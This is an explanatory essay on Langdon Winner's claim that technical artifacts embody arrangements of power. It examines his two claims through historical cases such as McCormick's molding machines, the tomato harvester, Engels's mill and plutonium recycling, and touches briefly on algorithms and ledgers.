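# Do Artifacts Have Politics? Winner's Thesis Applied to Algorithms and Distributed Ledgers

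## What does it mean to say that an artifact has politics?

To say that an artifact has politics is to say that a technical object, such as a bridge, a machine or a computer program, can embody a particular arrangement of power and authority among people. The phrase comes from Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), published in *Daedalus*. Winner reprinted it, lightly revised, in his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), and most later readers know it from the book.

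Winner, an American political theorist, studied at Berkeley in the early 1960s, where, as Bennett recounts in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (2021), Sheldon Wolin taught and advised him. He wrote rock criticism for *Rolling Stone* while working on his first book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), about the theme of technology out of control in political thought. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", he applied that theme to particular objects and asked how one would tell whether a given machine or road has anything political about it.

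### Politics in Winner's sense

Winner used "politics" to mean "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. An association need not be a state. Factories and ships also have politics in this sense, because some people in them give orders and others follow them. In ordinary English, a person's politics are their opinions or their party. The essay's title is absurd on that reading, as Winner admitted on the second page, where he said that people, not things, have politics.

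Under this definition, an artifact can have politics without being aligned with a party, expressing its designers' opinions, or having wishes of its own. It can exclude people simply because its designers never thought of them. Winner also distinguished political consequences from the harms that planners usually count, such as lost jobs, pollution or cancers. A power station that pollutes a river does harm, but the political question is who gains authority over whom when a society decides to run such stations.

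Armrests between the seats of a park bench prevent homeless people from lying down on it. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) cites the philosopher Robert Rosenberger's work on such benches. Although the bench itself has no view about homelessness, a council that installs it for this purpose has decided who may use a public place at night, and the decision takes effect every night without anyone having to repeat it.

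This definition is very wide, since nearly everything people make has some bearing on who may do what. A front-door lock, for example, gives authority to whoever holds the key. Winner set no threshold below which an artifact stops being political, so saying that a thing "has politics" tells us rather little unless we also say which arrangement of power is at stake, who gains by it, and how the object helps to bring it about.

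### Three views the essay corrects

When asked about the morality of a tool, most people give some version of the neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts carry no values and only their uses can be judged. A knife can cut bread or a throat, and the person using it gets the credit or blame. The physicist Harvey Brooks came close to this view when he said that technology opens up options and turns disastrous where it enters a society with weak values and little sense of the common welfare. He was speaking at the April 1979 conference that planned the *Daedalus* issue in which Winner's essay appeared. Winner attended the conference, and its transcript opens the issue, *Modern Technology* (1980), by Baker, Brooks and colleagues.

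Winner answered that a design can have consequences before anyone uses the thing for its stated purpose. In the case of the bench, the exclusion happened when somebody chose the armrests. Everyone who sits on the bench uses it properly, so someone who inspects only the uses will find nothing to object to. Describing artifacts only as tools with uses leaves out the design choice that excluded people.

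Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society to fit, goes wrong in another way. A determinist might explain the modern suburb by the car and the car by the state of engineering, and treat people only as adapting to the results. Winner called this view naive, and thought that anyone who had not noticed how social and economic forces shape technologies had made little progress in understanding them.

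Social scientists in particular usually answer determinism with what Winner called the social determination of technology, the view that only the social or economic system around a machine matters, not the machine itself. He granted that this had "an obvious wisdom", because it leads people to look for who paid for a device and who wanted it. But he objected that, taken literally, the view leaves nothing to explain once an investigator has found the power holders behind a machine. It treats the machine as one more outcome of class struggle or interest-group bargaining, no different in kind from a tax.

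Winner expressly offered his approach to complement this view, not to replace it. He could hardly have replaced it, because when a technology allows several designs, we can explain why one was chosen only by looking at the people who had a say in the design. A historian who examined only the bench would see its armrests but not learn who ordered them or why.

The object mainly makes a political choice last longer. Winner observed that choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit until the original freedom to choose has, for practical purposes, vanished. He compared technical innovations to laws and to the founding of states, which set a framework for generations. The bench suggests that this comparison understates how long objects can make a choice last. A by-law against sleeping in the park works only while wardens enforce it, and the next council can repeal it in an evening,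 whereas armrests that keep people from lying down need no wardens and cost money to remove. Explaining the bench only by the motives of the council that installed it misses this difference, which lies in the object itself.

### Mumford and other forerunners

In the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (2020) traced the idea that artifacts have politics back to Thucydides, who reports that Sparta objected to the long walls joining Athens to its port. The Spartans feared that the walls would tip the balance in a war and saw them as a sign that Athens was prepared to stand alone.

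The first forerunner Winner named in his 1980 essay was Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, whom he credited with the classic statement of one version of the idea. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics, in his account, is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy and remains under the direction of the craftsman or farmer. It is relatively weak but adapts and recovers well. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers and soldiers that were in effect machines with human parts. It was immensely powerful but vulnerable to disobedience, because a break in the chain of command could bring down the whole system.

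Mumford thought that automation had finally eliminated this weakness by removing the people. The modern system also offered its subjects what he called "a magnificent bribe." They could have every material comfort, as long as they asked only for what the system supplied and accepted all of it.

Winner adopted Mumford's idea that a way of making things can bring a way of ruling with it, but not his method. Mumford sorted whole civilisations into two categories, and he insisted that the danger to democracy came from a system that had put control over nature, and finally over human beings, at the centre of life, rather than from any specific discovery or invention. That makes his thesis hard to test on any given machine. Winner wanted to examine technologies case by case, and by 1980 many sweeping claims needed that scrutiny. Both critics and enthusiasts were assigning politics to machines,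 mostly without saying what they meant by it. The environmentalist Denis Hayes had written that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state, and the historian Daniel Boorstin had credited television with the power to create a new democratic world.

### The two claims

Winner separated two things that such statements can mean.

The first claim is that the design of a flexible technology can settle a dispute in a community or favour one group over another. A different design would have done the same job but left people in a different relation to each other, so the choice of design makes the technology political.

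The second claim is that some technologies are inherently political, in that they require, or are strongly compatible with, a particular form of authority. The important decision is whether to adopt such a technology at all, because redesigning it or changing the government would not alter its political effects much.

The bench falls under the first claim because it would still be a bench without armrests, and maintaining it requires no hierarchy of command. Winner's clearest example of the second claim was the atom bomb, which he thought any society, democratic or not, must put under a rigid chain of command.

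The two claims need different evidence. Supporting the first means pointing to another workable design and showing who gained from its rejection. The second, in its strict form, is much harder to support, because it means showing that no other arrangement of authority would work. One well-run counterexample would seriously weaken the claim that a technology requires a particular arrangement, though it would do less to weaken the claim that the two are "strongly compatible". Winner called arguments of this second kind more troublesome, but also closer to the heart of the matter.

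The second claim is narrower than technological determinism, though the two can sound alike. A determinist holds that the technology was coming anyway, while Winner's claim is conditional: if a society adopts the technology, it also takes on a particular form of authority. The society remains free to refuse. In 1980 Winner wrote that to choose such a technology is "to choose a particular form of political life", and in the 1986 book version he made this a little harsher by inserting the word "unalterably". Yet in both versions he also grants that nothing in a world made by humans is required in an absolute sense. The necessity he had in mind was practical, like a car's need for wheels.

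Winner thought each claim was true of some technologies, and that sometimes each was true of a different part of the same technology. Some features of a communication system, for instance, may be open to redesign while others are not. He thought that people who disagree about what a technology means for public life are often disagreeing about which claim applies.

### From steel to software

Winner's examples were mostly heavy objects, and he defined technologies as pieces or systems of "hardware of a specific kind". But he also included software when he listed programs and modes of access among the matters still open to dispute after an organisation has decided to install computers.

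An algorithm is a finite list of explicit steps that turns an input into an output, and a computer program states such steps in a form a machine can carry out. A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep in matching copies under shared rules. The best-known kind is the blockchain, which Bitcoin uses.

Algorithms and distributed ledgers both raise Winner's question because software applies its rules automatically to everyone who uses it. A web form that rejects surnames shorter than two letters, for example, turns away every applicant with a one-letter surname, and there is no clerk to notice the problem and make an exception. People can argue, plead or look away when a written regulation is enforced, but a program's code both states the rule and enforces it. The media scholar Taina Bucher, whom Longo and Coeckelbergh quote, called algorithms a "really blatant example" of the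 logic of Winner's bridge case, since they explicitly decide, order and filter. Lucas Introna and David Wood had made a similar argument about facial recognition software in 2004.

The likeness has limits. Automatic enforcement makes a rule effective but does not by itself show that the rule favours anyone. The surname check may be an oversight that a programmer would fix within an hour of a complaint, whereas a mistake in concrete is harder to correct. Much of Winner's argument rests on choices becoming fixed in material things, so how well it applies to a program depends partly on how easily the program's owner can rewrite it.

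### Reception

Winner recalled that many social scientists at first dismissed the essay's question as a blunder, or as a distraction from more urgent matters such as class struggle and elections. Philosophers of technology were more receptive. Many of them were tiring of grand accounts of technology in general, such as those of Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, and were moving to the study of particular devices in daily life. This move is now called the empirical turn, and its advocates regularly used Winner's examples of bridges and machines to show what such study could uncover.

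By 2020, Winner's thesis had become respectable. That year the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its career award, the Bernal Prize, jointly with the anthropologist Sharon Traweek. *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize* (Gallagher, 2020) described the essay as among the most widely read and cited writings in its field. In the preface to a new edition, Winner wrote that his "once bizarre heresy" seemed at times to have turned into "a weary truism". Loeb's review of that edition, *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, agreed that the claim hardly needed arguing any more. It may still need arguing, however, because general agreement that artifacts have politics doesn't establish anything about a particular search engine or ledger, and people can easily accept the slogan without specifying which of the two claims they mean.

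Scholars have continued to adapt Winner's question. *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025), an article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, reframes it in terms of political economy. Springer commissioned a volume of essays, Fox and Cressman's *Arrangements of Power* (2026), to mark the lifetime achievement award Winner received at the 2023 meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Technology. The volume's title comes from Winner's definition of politics. One of its chapters, Williams's *On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (2026), examines what systems that seem to replicate human speech and thought actually do, and how they do it.

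In part of the opening chapter, Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that philosophers have read Winner's well-known essay in isolation and so learned to look at single objects and their direct effects. They recommend reading it beside another of his papers, "Technologies as Forms of Life", which argues that telephones, cars and computers become so much a part of daily life that we can scarcely imagine living without them. On this reading, asking whom a device favours is not enough, because devices also help to make the shared world in which people can meet and dispute as citizens at all. They think neglecting this wider role matters most for AI and blockchains, which a person seldom encounters as a single object, as they would a bench.

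## How can a design settle a political question?

A design can favour some people because somebody wanted it to, because nobody thought about the people it would hurt, or because the process of developing it was biased towards certain interests from the start. Winner gave examples of all three to support the first claim. His best-known example, the low bridges on Long Island, is a case of alleged intention, but his example of a Chicago foundry shows in more detail how a motive can lead to the use of a particular machine.

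### McCormick's molding machines

In the mid-1880s, skilled molders cast the iron parts for reaping machines at Cyrus McCormick II's Chicago factory. Most of them belonged to the National Union of Iron Molders. Winner, relying on the historian Robert Ozanne, wrote that McCormick installed pneumatic molding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000 to get rid of the men who had organised the union. Unskilled labourers ran the machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than before. McCormick stopped using the machines after three years, but by then the union was broken.

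Toharia (1984), in *Extracción de trabajo y cambio técnico*, confirmed the motive from the company's papers. In December 1884 McCormick had cut the pay of pieceworkers, including the molders, by 15 per cent. The molders struck and won. Output that season fell by 11 per cent and profits halved. In *Victory in the McCormick's Strike* (April 1885), Parsons quoted a member of the strike committee who gave "persecution" as the main cause of the strike in the foundry. In March 1885 the company wrote to an Indianapolis manufacturer about its molding machines, asking whether they needed experienced men to run them and mentioning trouble with some of its own molders. Toharia concluded that the company never considered whether the machines would make casting cheaper or more efficient.

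The same papers weaken other parts of the story. According to the treasurer's monthly reports, the firm spent about $70,000 on molding machines, a seventh of Ozanne's figure, though this was still its largest outlay on machinery since 1879. The machines also did only one of the molder's jobs, packing the clay, so they could not replace him. The molders never expected them to work, and they had reason for doubt. Failed machines were a standing joke in the trade, and Kennedy (1911), in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry*, remembered them rusting in foundry yards.

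When the union's representatives met McCormick in February 1886, they objected to five non-union molders he had hired and to the company's breach of a union rule that allowed each molder only one helper. They did not raise the issue of the machines. A molder with several helpers could keep the delicate work for himself and leave the rest to lower-paid men, and the company, not the union, would then set the terms of work in the foundry. McCormick raised wages at once but did not give way on either point. The molders voted to strike, and he locked the workforce out. On 3 May, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, police brutality against strikers outside the plant led directly to the next night's protest meeting at Haymarket Square, where a bomb went off. After Haymarket, the molders had no chance of recovering their old position.

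Toharia thought that the change in who controlled the foundry mattered more than the machinery. If he is right, the case is strong evidence that a firm will buy machines to gain power and lose money by doing so, because labour productivity at the works fell in 1886 and the labour cost of each reaper rose. It is weaker evidence that the design of the machines settled anything. McCormick needed a plausible way to run a foundry without the union, and perhaps any machine that looked workable for a season would have done. Kennedy tells of a molder who beat a machine in a race, which helped the owner by setting a faster pace for hand work. McCormick scrapped his machines but kept the control he had won, which fits badly with the idea that a political choice survives because someone has built it into an object.

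### Exclusion without intent

Winner worried that such stories sounded "almost conspiratorial", so he turned to a case he attributed more to long-standing neglect than to anyone's active intention. In the 1970s the American disability movement pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing fixtures made it impossible for many disabled people to move about freely, which excluded them from public life. An architect who puts five steps in front of a town hall may never have thought about wheelchair users, but the steps keep them out of a council meeting as surely as a rule against them would.

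We can see the politics in this case without letters or diaries that prove a motive. Engineers and builders later produced accessible designs, which is direct evidence that other designs would have worked. A bus with a lift still carries everyone else. The neglect of disabled people was political in the sense that designers seldom overlook the people who commission their work, and disabled people had rarely commissioned it. The rebuilding also suggests that people can reverse design choices after construction, once a movement is strong enough to get the work funded.

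### The tomato harvester

Winner thought that many of the most important cases fit neither the category "intended" nor "unintended". Research and investment may regularly produce breakthroughs for some groups and setbacks for others, although nobody means any harm. His example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It cuts whole plants from the ground and shakes the fruit loose. On the first versions, a crew riding on the machine sorted the tomatoes by hand. Previously, pickers had gone through each field three or four times.

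The harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which only a large farm could hope to earn back. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as the crop grew. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Other accounts also report a fall in the number of growers, which The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* puts at 82 per cent by 1971. The job losses are less certain. Opponents of the machine, who had no reason to play them down, later spoke of 18,000 workers. Labour policy also played a part. At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero program, which had brought Mexican guest workers to American farms. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary of research by Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, reports that employers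 responded by adopting labour-saving machines instead of raising wages. The timing of the tomato harvester's spread is consistent with this. The historian Carolyn de la Peña (2013) reports that about 60 machines picked 1 per cent of California's industrial tomatoes in 1963, four years after the researchers had found a tomato and a machine that worked together. By 1968 more than 1,450 machines were picking 95 per cent.

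Nobody seems to have planned the concentration of the industry. Winner cited two critics of the harvester, William Friedland and Amy Barton, who said its inventors had no such wish. De la Peña's history supports them, but it also casts doubt on the idea that the research process favoured big farming. The plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen worked with little money and no research assistance, and their colleagues laughed at them for nearly a decade. The tomato industry was not yet pressing for automation. If the university's research did favour big farming, this project benefited little from that bias in the 1950s.

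The tilt is easier to see after the machine went on sale. Buyers had to expand to pay for it. Many moved to flat, well-irrigated land around Fresno, and all of them had to learn to "grow for the machine", as its manufacturer, Ernest Blackwelder, put it. Financiers and the university's farm advisers helped them make these changes. Canneries refitted their plants for machine-picked tomatoes and, according to a Switzer Network profile, reversed their practice of paying a premium for hand-picked ones. Small growers who wanted to carry on as before were then at a disadvantage with the canneries as well as on cost.

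Even so, a general bias in agricultural research cannot explain everything. In *Replacing humans with machines*, Baur and Iles compared attempts to mechanise tomatoes, nuts, peaches and lettuce in California between 1945 and 1980. They found that the outcomes varied, and depended partly on biology, supply chains, and beliefs about labour, race and immigration. They also found that engineers and their supporters described mechanisation as a struggle of humans against nature, which hid conflicts among agribusiness, farmers and farm workers.

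In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers, and several farm workers sued the University of California. They argued that its research on mechanisation served large agribusiness at the expense of small farmers, workers and consumers. They also alleged that some of the university's regents held interests in firms that gained from the research, but the only claim to reach judgment concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives federal money to agricultural research stations. The plaintiffs won in November 1987. As the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported, Judge Raymond Marsh held that the university had to give small farmers "primary consideration" in federally funded projects, and gave it 90 days to produce a plan.

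The victory lasted eighteen months, until an appeal court reversed the judgment in May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, the presiding judge, Low (1989), wrote that the phrase "small family farmer" appears nowhere in the Act and that the courts are not the forum for debating national farm policy. He also noted that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that injured small farmers or anyone else. The university therefore won on the meaning of a statute, and the appeal court did not decide whether its research had favoured large growers. De la Peña nevertheless credits the lawsuit with prompting a new concern for workers in the university's agricultural research.

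### Whether to adopt, and what to build

People can dispute whether to have a technology at all, as they did with dams, pesticides and supersonic airliners, or they can dispute its features once they accept it. In one of Winner's examples, a utility has won permission for a power line, but people living nearby may still argue about its route and the shape of its towers.

The tomato harvester went through both. Growers had already adopted it when manufacturers began adding electronic sorters, which used infrared light and colour sensors to tell green tomatoes from ripe ones. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reported that the sorters cut the crew on a machine from 20 workers to 5 and replaced 5,000 farm workers in the 1976 harvest. The earlier machine had still required these workers, so they could consistently have accepted the harvester and opposed the sorter.

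The clearest comparison of features comes from the historian David Noble, who studied two ways of automating machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Under record/playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. Under numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and wrote them as coded instructions, often in an office away from the shop floor. The basic components were similar, as Winner noted, but the choice had serious consequences for struggles between managers and workers. A firm using record/playback still depended on a machinist for every new part, whereas one using numerical control could give that work to staff it supervised more closely and leave the machinist to load the metal and watch.

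For the first claim, this case offers a rival design that would have left workers with more power, which the McCormick case lacks. But the comparison is fair only for parts that both systems could make. Nobody can record a machinist cutting a curve that is too complex to cut by hand, so for such parts numerical control had an advantage that had nothing to do with authority in the workshop. Numerical control made it easier for managers to take over the planning of the work, but they still had to decide to do so, since they could have trained machinists to program the machines.

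### Designs compared with laws

Winner's comparison of innovations with laws depends on timing, since people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology. In the tomato industry, that choice became hard to reverse within about five years. By then canneries had rebuilt their lines, farmers had relearned when to plant, how to irrigate and which pesticides to use, and the hand-picking crews had gone elsewhere. A grower who had paid between $50,000 and $200,000 for a machine needed to plant more land with tomatoes to recover the money, and could hardly go back to growing a few acres as a sideline.

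The comparison makes early choice look easier than it is. Legislators usually have some idea of what a bill is meant to do. The harvester would have been easiest to redirect in the 1950s, but most people who knew about the project then thought it would fail. Anyone voting at that stage on what it would do to rural California would have been guessing. By the time anyone could count the farms that had closed, nearly the whole crop depended on the machine.

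It is also hard to say who votes on a design. At McCormick's, the owner and his managers decided, and the molders could only strike. The University of California had a formal procedure in which its own reviewers judged each project's scientific merit and the US Department of Agriculture checked that projects with Hatch Act money complied with the Act. But Low recorded that the university did not claim to have any process for assessing how its research would affect a particular group. The pickers had no vote. Growers voted, in a sense, by buying the machine or refusing it, although those who refused still had to compete with those who had bought it.

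Repeal is harder still. A parliament can repeal what an earlier parliament enacted, but growers adopted the harvester one purchase at a time, and no single body could reverse that. The plaintiffs of 1979 wanted the university to stop spending public money on such projects; they did not ask a court to take the machines out of the fields. McCormick, by contrast, could discard his machines whenever he liked, because he owned them all.

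Like a law, an innovation can govern many people's lives for a long time, but it usually lacks a law's public debate, recorded vote and procedure for repeal. Calling a design a kind of legislation therefore describes its effects, not its legitimacy. This does not refute Winner, who complained that people give design choices too little of the attention they give to political rules.

### Unequal effects and political order

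Almost every new machine helps some people more than others. Showing that a design had unequal effects requires comparing what different groups gained and lost, and for the tomato harvester the inequality is plain. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* cites a 1970 estimate by economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler of gross social gains of around 1,000 per cent, far above the potential losses to laid-off workers and failed farms. Consumers got cheaper tomatoes, but nobody compensated the losers or, in most cases, even identified them.

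Winner made a stronger claim, calling the harvester "an embodiment" of a social order that rewards some and punishes others. Supporting that claim requires evidence that the unequal effects came from the design itself and not from something that happened at the same time. The evidence is good for the small growers, because the machine's price and the acreage it required drove many of them out. It is mixed for the pickers, because the end of the bracero program changed the labour supply just as the machines arrived.

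The claim also needs a workable alternative that would have treated people differently. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* recounts that other teams, including one at Michigan State University, developed different harvesting mechanisms. But small farms might not have been able to afford those, and Winner named no cheaper machine that the university had passed over. The alternative might have been to spend the money on something else, such as the help with management, finance and marketing that the plaintiffs' lawyers said small farmers needed. In that case the politics lay more in the choice of what to research than in the machine's design.

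Finally, there must be evidence that the result was no accident. With McCormick, a letter is enough because one man's motive explains the purchase. No one person is responsible for a biased process, so the evidence has to come from many projects. Winner pointed to decades of research at public agricultural colleges that had tended to favour large agribusiness, and cited James Hightower's critical history *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times*. Reviewing projects without considering who will gain allows such a bias but does not prove that there was one. During the lawsuit, the university's research station had between 1,000 and 1,400 approved projects under way. Counting how many of them suited small farms, and comparing them with the proposals that reviewers had rejected, would test the claim far better than the history of one machine.

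## Can a technology require a particular form of authority?

Winner's second claim is that anyone who adopts certain technologies must also accept a particular way of giving and taking orders. These technologies don't allow the choice of design that lets a town hall have a ramp instead of steps, or a machine tool follow a machinist's movements instead of a programmer's code. The best-known arguments for this claim concern large machines that many people have to run together.

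### The mill and its masters

Friedrich Engels's 1872 essay *On Authority* answered anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. Engels asked them to suppose that the revolution had succeeded and that the workers owned the land and the machines. He argued that little would change in a cotton-spinning mill. The cotton would still have to pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everyone would still have to keep the hours set by the steam engine. A railway needs the same precise timing to avoid accidents. On a ship in danger at sea, everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

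Engels defined authority broadly, as any imposition of another's will on ours, whereas Winner presented his argument as a case for rigid discipline under the people in charge. In Engels's example of a mill, the workers first agree on their hours, then settle other questions through a delegate or, "if possible, by a majority vote". He counted the vote as authoritarian too, because the losing side must comply. Among his other examples, a committee carrying out the majority's decisions could run the railway, and only the ship in danger needs a single commander. Most of his argument therefore establishes that people who share an engine need some way of making decisions that bind them all, which a democratic co-operative has.

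Winner contrasted Engels with his collaborator Karl Marx, who predicted in *Capital Volume One* that mechanisation would make the old hierarchy of the workshop obsolete. In hand manufacture, a worker might spend a lifetime on one operation. In an automatic factory, the machinery drives the work, so people can change places without stopping it, and Marx thought that modern industry needed workers who could switch between many tasks. He argued that owners kept lifelong specialisation anyway because it made workers cheaper and more dependent.

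Marx and Engels were closer than this contrast suggests. Marx also held that large-scale work needs a directing authority, as an orchestra needs a conductor and a solo violinist does not. He went further than Engels by dividing the factory owner's control into two functions, coordinating the work and getting as much labour as possible out of workers who resist. He compared managers and foremen to the officers and sergeants of an army, and called the factory's code of fines a "capitalistic caricature" of the rules that any large shared enterprise would need.

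In a footnote, Marx quoted *The Spectator*, which admitted that workers' co-operatives at Rochdale in Lancashire had run shops and mills successfully, but complained that they left no clear place for masters. If that was right, a mill can run without a mill owner, though it still needs direction. Someone who had seen only privately owned mills could not have known this, because direction and private ownership would always have appeared together.

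### Captains and managers

Plato used the example of a ship long before Engels. Winner read him as holding that a ship at sea needs one captain and an unquestioningly obedient crew, and that a state, by analogy, needs the same. In *The Republic*, however, the captain is taller and stronger than his crew but rather deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to steer. Plato's true pilot deserves the helm because he has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds. Plato is arguing that a pilot needs knowledge, and obeying the captain in the story would not save the ship. He did think that the pilot should steer whether the others liked it or not, but a crew that recognised skill could also choose him.

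Some crews chose how they were governed. *An-arrgh-chy* (Leeson 2007) describes how pirates wrote democratic constitutions and used checks and balances to stop their captains from preying on them. They elected a captain and could depose him, but in a chase or a battle they obeyed him without argument. Merchant sailors on similar ships served under captains appointed by the owners. Ownership can explain this difference where the ships themselves cannot, since pirates had stolen their ships and held them in common.

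Engels describes the need for a single commander at sea "in time of danger", such as a storm, when a slow decision can drown everyone. At the dock, a slow decision takes only an afternoon, so the crew can safely vote there on who will command, where to sail and how to divide the takings. A ship may thus require one commander for some hours of a voyage without requiring that he own the ship, appoint himself or set the wages.

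For railroads, Winner relied on *The Visible Hand* (1977), by the business historian Alfred Chandler. Chandler argued that operating railroads required the first administrative hierarchies in American business. Trains, track and stations spread over a large territory needed constant supervision, which the small family firm, until then the usual form of business, could not provide. Companies therefore appointed managers for each area and executives above them to monitor and coordinate their work. The Western Railroad in Massachusetts drew up one of the earliest such structures after a head-on collision in 1841.

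This is good evidence against the family firm but weaker evidence that the corporate hierarchy was the only alternative, because Chandler compared the form that failed with the one that replaced it and, as Winner noted, did not speculate about other forms.

### The bomb and plutonium

Winner argued that every atom bomb needs a centralised chain of command, closed to anything that might make the weapon's behaviour unpredictable. He added that democracies must try to stop the habits of that command from spreading into the rest of political life.

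Plutonium raised the prospect of such spreading. Reactors produce it as a by-product, and reprocessing plants can separate it from used fuel for use in new fuel. Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, asked how this would affect civil liberties in the United States. A thief would need massive lead containers to move plutonium still mixed with radioactive waste, but a few people could carry enough separated plutonium for a bomb without heavy shielding. Accounting could not rule out theft, because the rules tolerated an error of 0.5 per cent, and a patient employee could remove a bomb's worth within that margin.

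Ayres expected the government to respond with loyalty investigations, informers and wiretaps, and, after a theft, with searches of whole cities and temporary martial law. Some of this had already begun. In 1974 Congress authorised inquiries into the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people handling such material. At the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie-detector tests that included questions about union membership, talking to reporters and affairs with colleagues. Those who refused lost their posts and went to menial jobs.

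His argument concerned recycling rather than nuclear power in general. He wrote that the private nuclear industry had operated for two decades without seriously threatening civil liberties. He described pressures on judges and legislators rather than an inevitable outcome, and he wanted the country to weigh those pressures before it began recycling.

### Required or compatible, inside or outside

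Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority from those that are only strongly compatible with one. He also asked whether the form of authority applies to internal conditions, meaning relations among the people who run the system, or to external conditions, meaning relations in the society around it.

| Case | Strength of the claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Engels's mill, railway and ship | Required | Internal |
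| Plato's ship | Required | Internal, then extended to the state by analogy |
| Chandler's railroads | Required | Internal |
| Atom bomb | Required | Internal |
| Ayres's plutonium recycling | Strong pressure, short of a requirement | Internal for plant workers, external for everyone else |
| Solar energy, according to its advocates | Strongly compatible | External |

Engels separated conditions inside the factory from those in the wider society. He expected the political state to disappear after the revolution while the mill kept its fixed hours. Winner was less sure that the two stay separate, and cited a study of American executives who were impatient with "one man one vote" and saw the corporation as a model for the rest of society. He called the findings far from conclusive. They concern what executives wanted. Even if the public came to share the executives' views, the cause might be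 the prestige of business rather than the machines.

The practical necessity that Winner had in mind is weaker than logical necessity. A statement is logically necessary if denying it is a contradiction, as with the statement that a triangle has three sides. It is not a contradiction to describe a warhead controlled by a town meeting. The objection is that the arrangement would not work, which experience can confirm or refute. Practical necessity also always depends on a purpose, since the car in Winner's example needs wheels to travel but not to be exhibited in a museum.

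### A version that can be tested

Once we include the purpose, the strict form of the second claim is that a technology T requires a form of authority S if no feasible arrangement without S can run T to a standard P. To test this, we would list the feasible arrangements, remove those that fall short of P, and check whether all the remaining ones include S. If any of them lacks S, the claim fails at that standard. If no arrangement meets P, the question does not arise.

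Winner's weaker claim is that a technology can be strongly compatible with a particular form of authority without requiring it. This holds if that form achieves a given purpose with clearly less expense or trouble than the alternatives, and fails if the alternatives generally work just as easily. Claims that distributed ledgers must spread power, or that AI must concentrate it, need the same comparison.

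Much of the politics lies in the choice of P, the standard an arrangement must meet. Raising the standard can only shorten the list of arrangements that meet it, so a defender of hierarchy can make almost any hierarchy look necessary by demanding enough speed or a low enough cost, while a critic can make it look unnecessary by demanding less. Chandler's case rested on the safe, regular and reliable movement of goods and passengers, and each of those requirements rules out some arrangements. Suppose a railway run by elected committees takes a week to change its timetable. It might be safe and regular enough, but fail if customers expect a new route within an hour of a blocked line.

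On many of Britain's heritage railways, volunteers drive the trains, and members of a supporting society help choose the people who run the line. These railways usually keep to 25 miles an hour and carry tourists who are in no hurry. No national network could work to that standard. Even there, drivers don't vote on whether to obey a red signal. This suggests that the signalman's authority is needed to run trains safely on shared track, whereas much of Chandler's executive hierarchy is needed only to run many trains fast, far and at a profit.

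The people who set P often do not live under S. If a board decides that the railway must move freight at the lowest possible cost, it has settled much about who will give orders before anyone asks an engineer what running the trains requires. The other terms can also be stretched. When Engels let S cover majority votes, he made his claim easy to defend but much weaker. "Feasible" can mean feasible with the present workforce, or feasible after ten years of training a different one.

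Winner wrote that whether large systems require central management is "not solely empirical", and that we must weigh claims of practical necessity against other moral claims, such as the good of letting sailors share in command. He complained that people can counter any appeal to liberty or equality with "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". The reply works because it treats the meaning of "run" as settled. Winner objected that it silences other values, but he did not go on to say that the standard of a well-run railroad already reflects values.

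The second claim is still more than a matter of taste, because some standards are barely negotiable. Hardly anyone would accept regular train collisions in exchange for more democratic control of the signals. If a technology needs a particular form of authority to meet any standard people could reasonably accept, that requirement is as strong as a practical requirement can be.

### Plutonium in democracies

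The United States never really tested Ayres's fear, because President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977 and American utilities did not take up recycled plutonium after Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. Security tightened anyway. According to Diamond (1981), American rules already provided for physical barriers, surveillance, alarms and, when necessary, deadly force at nuclear sites.

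The threat behind these measures had so far been modest. In *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a 1977 report, the US Office of Technology Assessment counted 288 threats or violent incidents against American nuclear sites and related offices between 1969 and 1975, 240 of them bomb threats. It found no evidence that any group anywhere had tried to get plutonium for a weapon. It also warned that there had been few reactors in those years, and that recycling plutonium would give attackers more targets. By then, regulators were introducing full background investigations for staff who might help steal weapons-grade material.

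Other countries went ahead with separating or recycling plutonium. France has used recycled plutonium in its power reactors since 1987 and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. Britain separated plutonium at Sellafield until 2022 and still stores well over a hundred tonnes of it. Japan began using recycled plutonium fuel commercially in 2009. All three kept contested elections and independent courts, which is enough to refute the strict external claim that Denis Hayes came close to making when he warned of totalitarianism.

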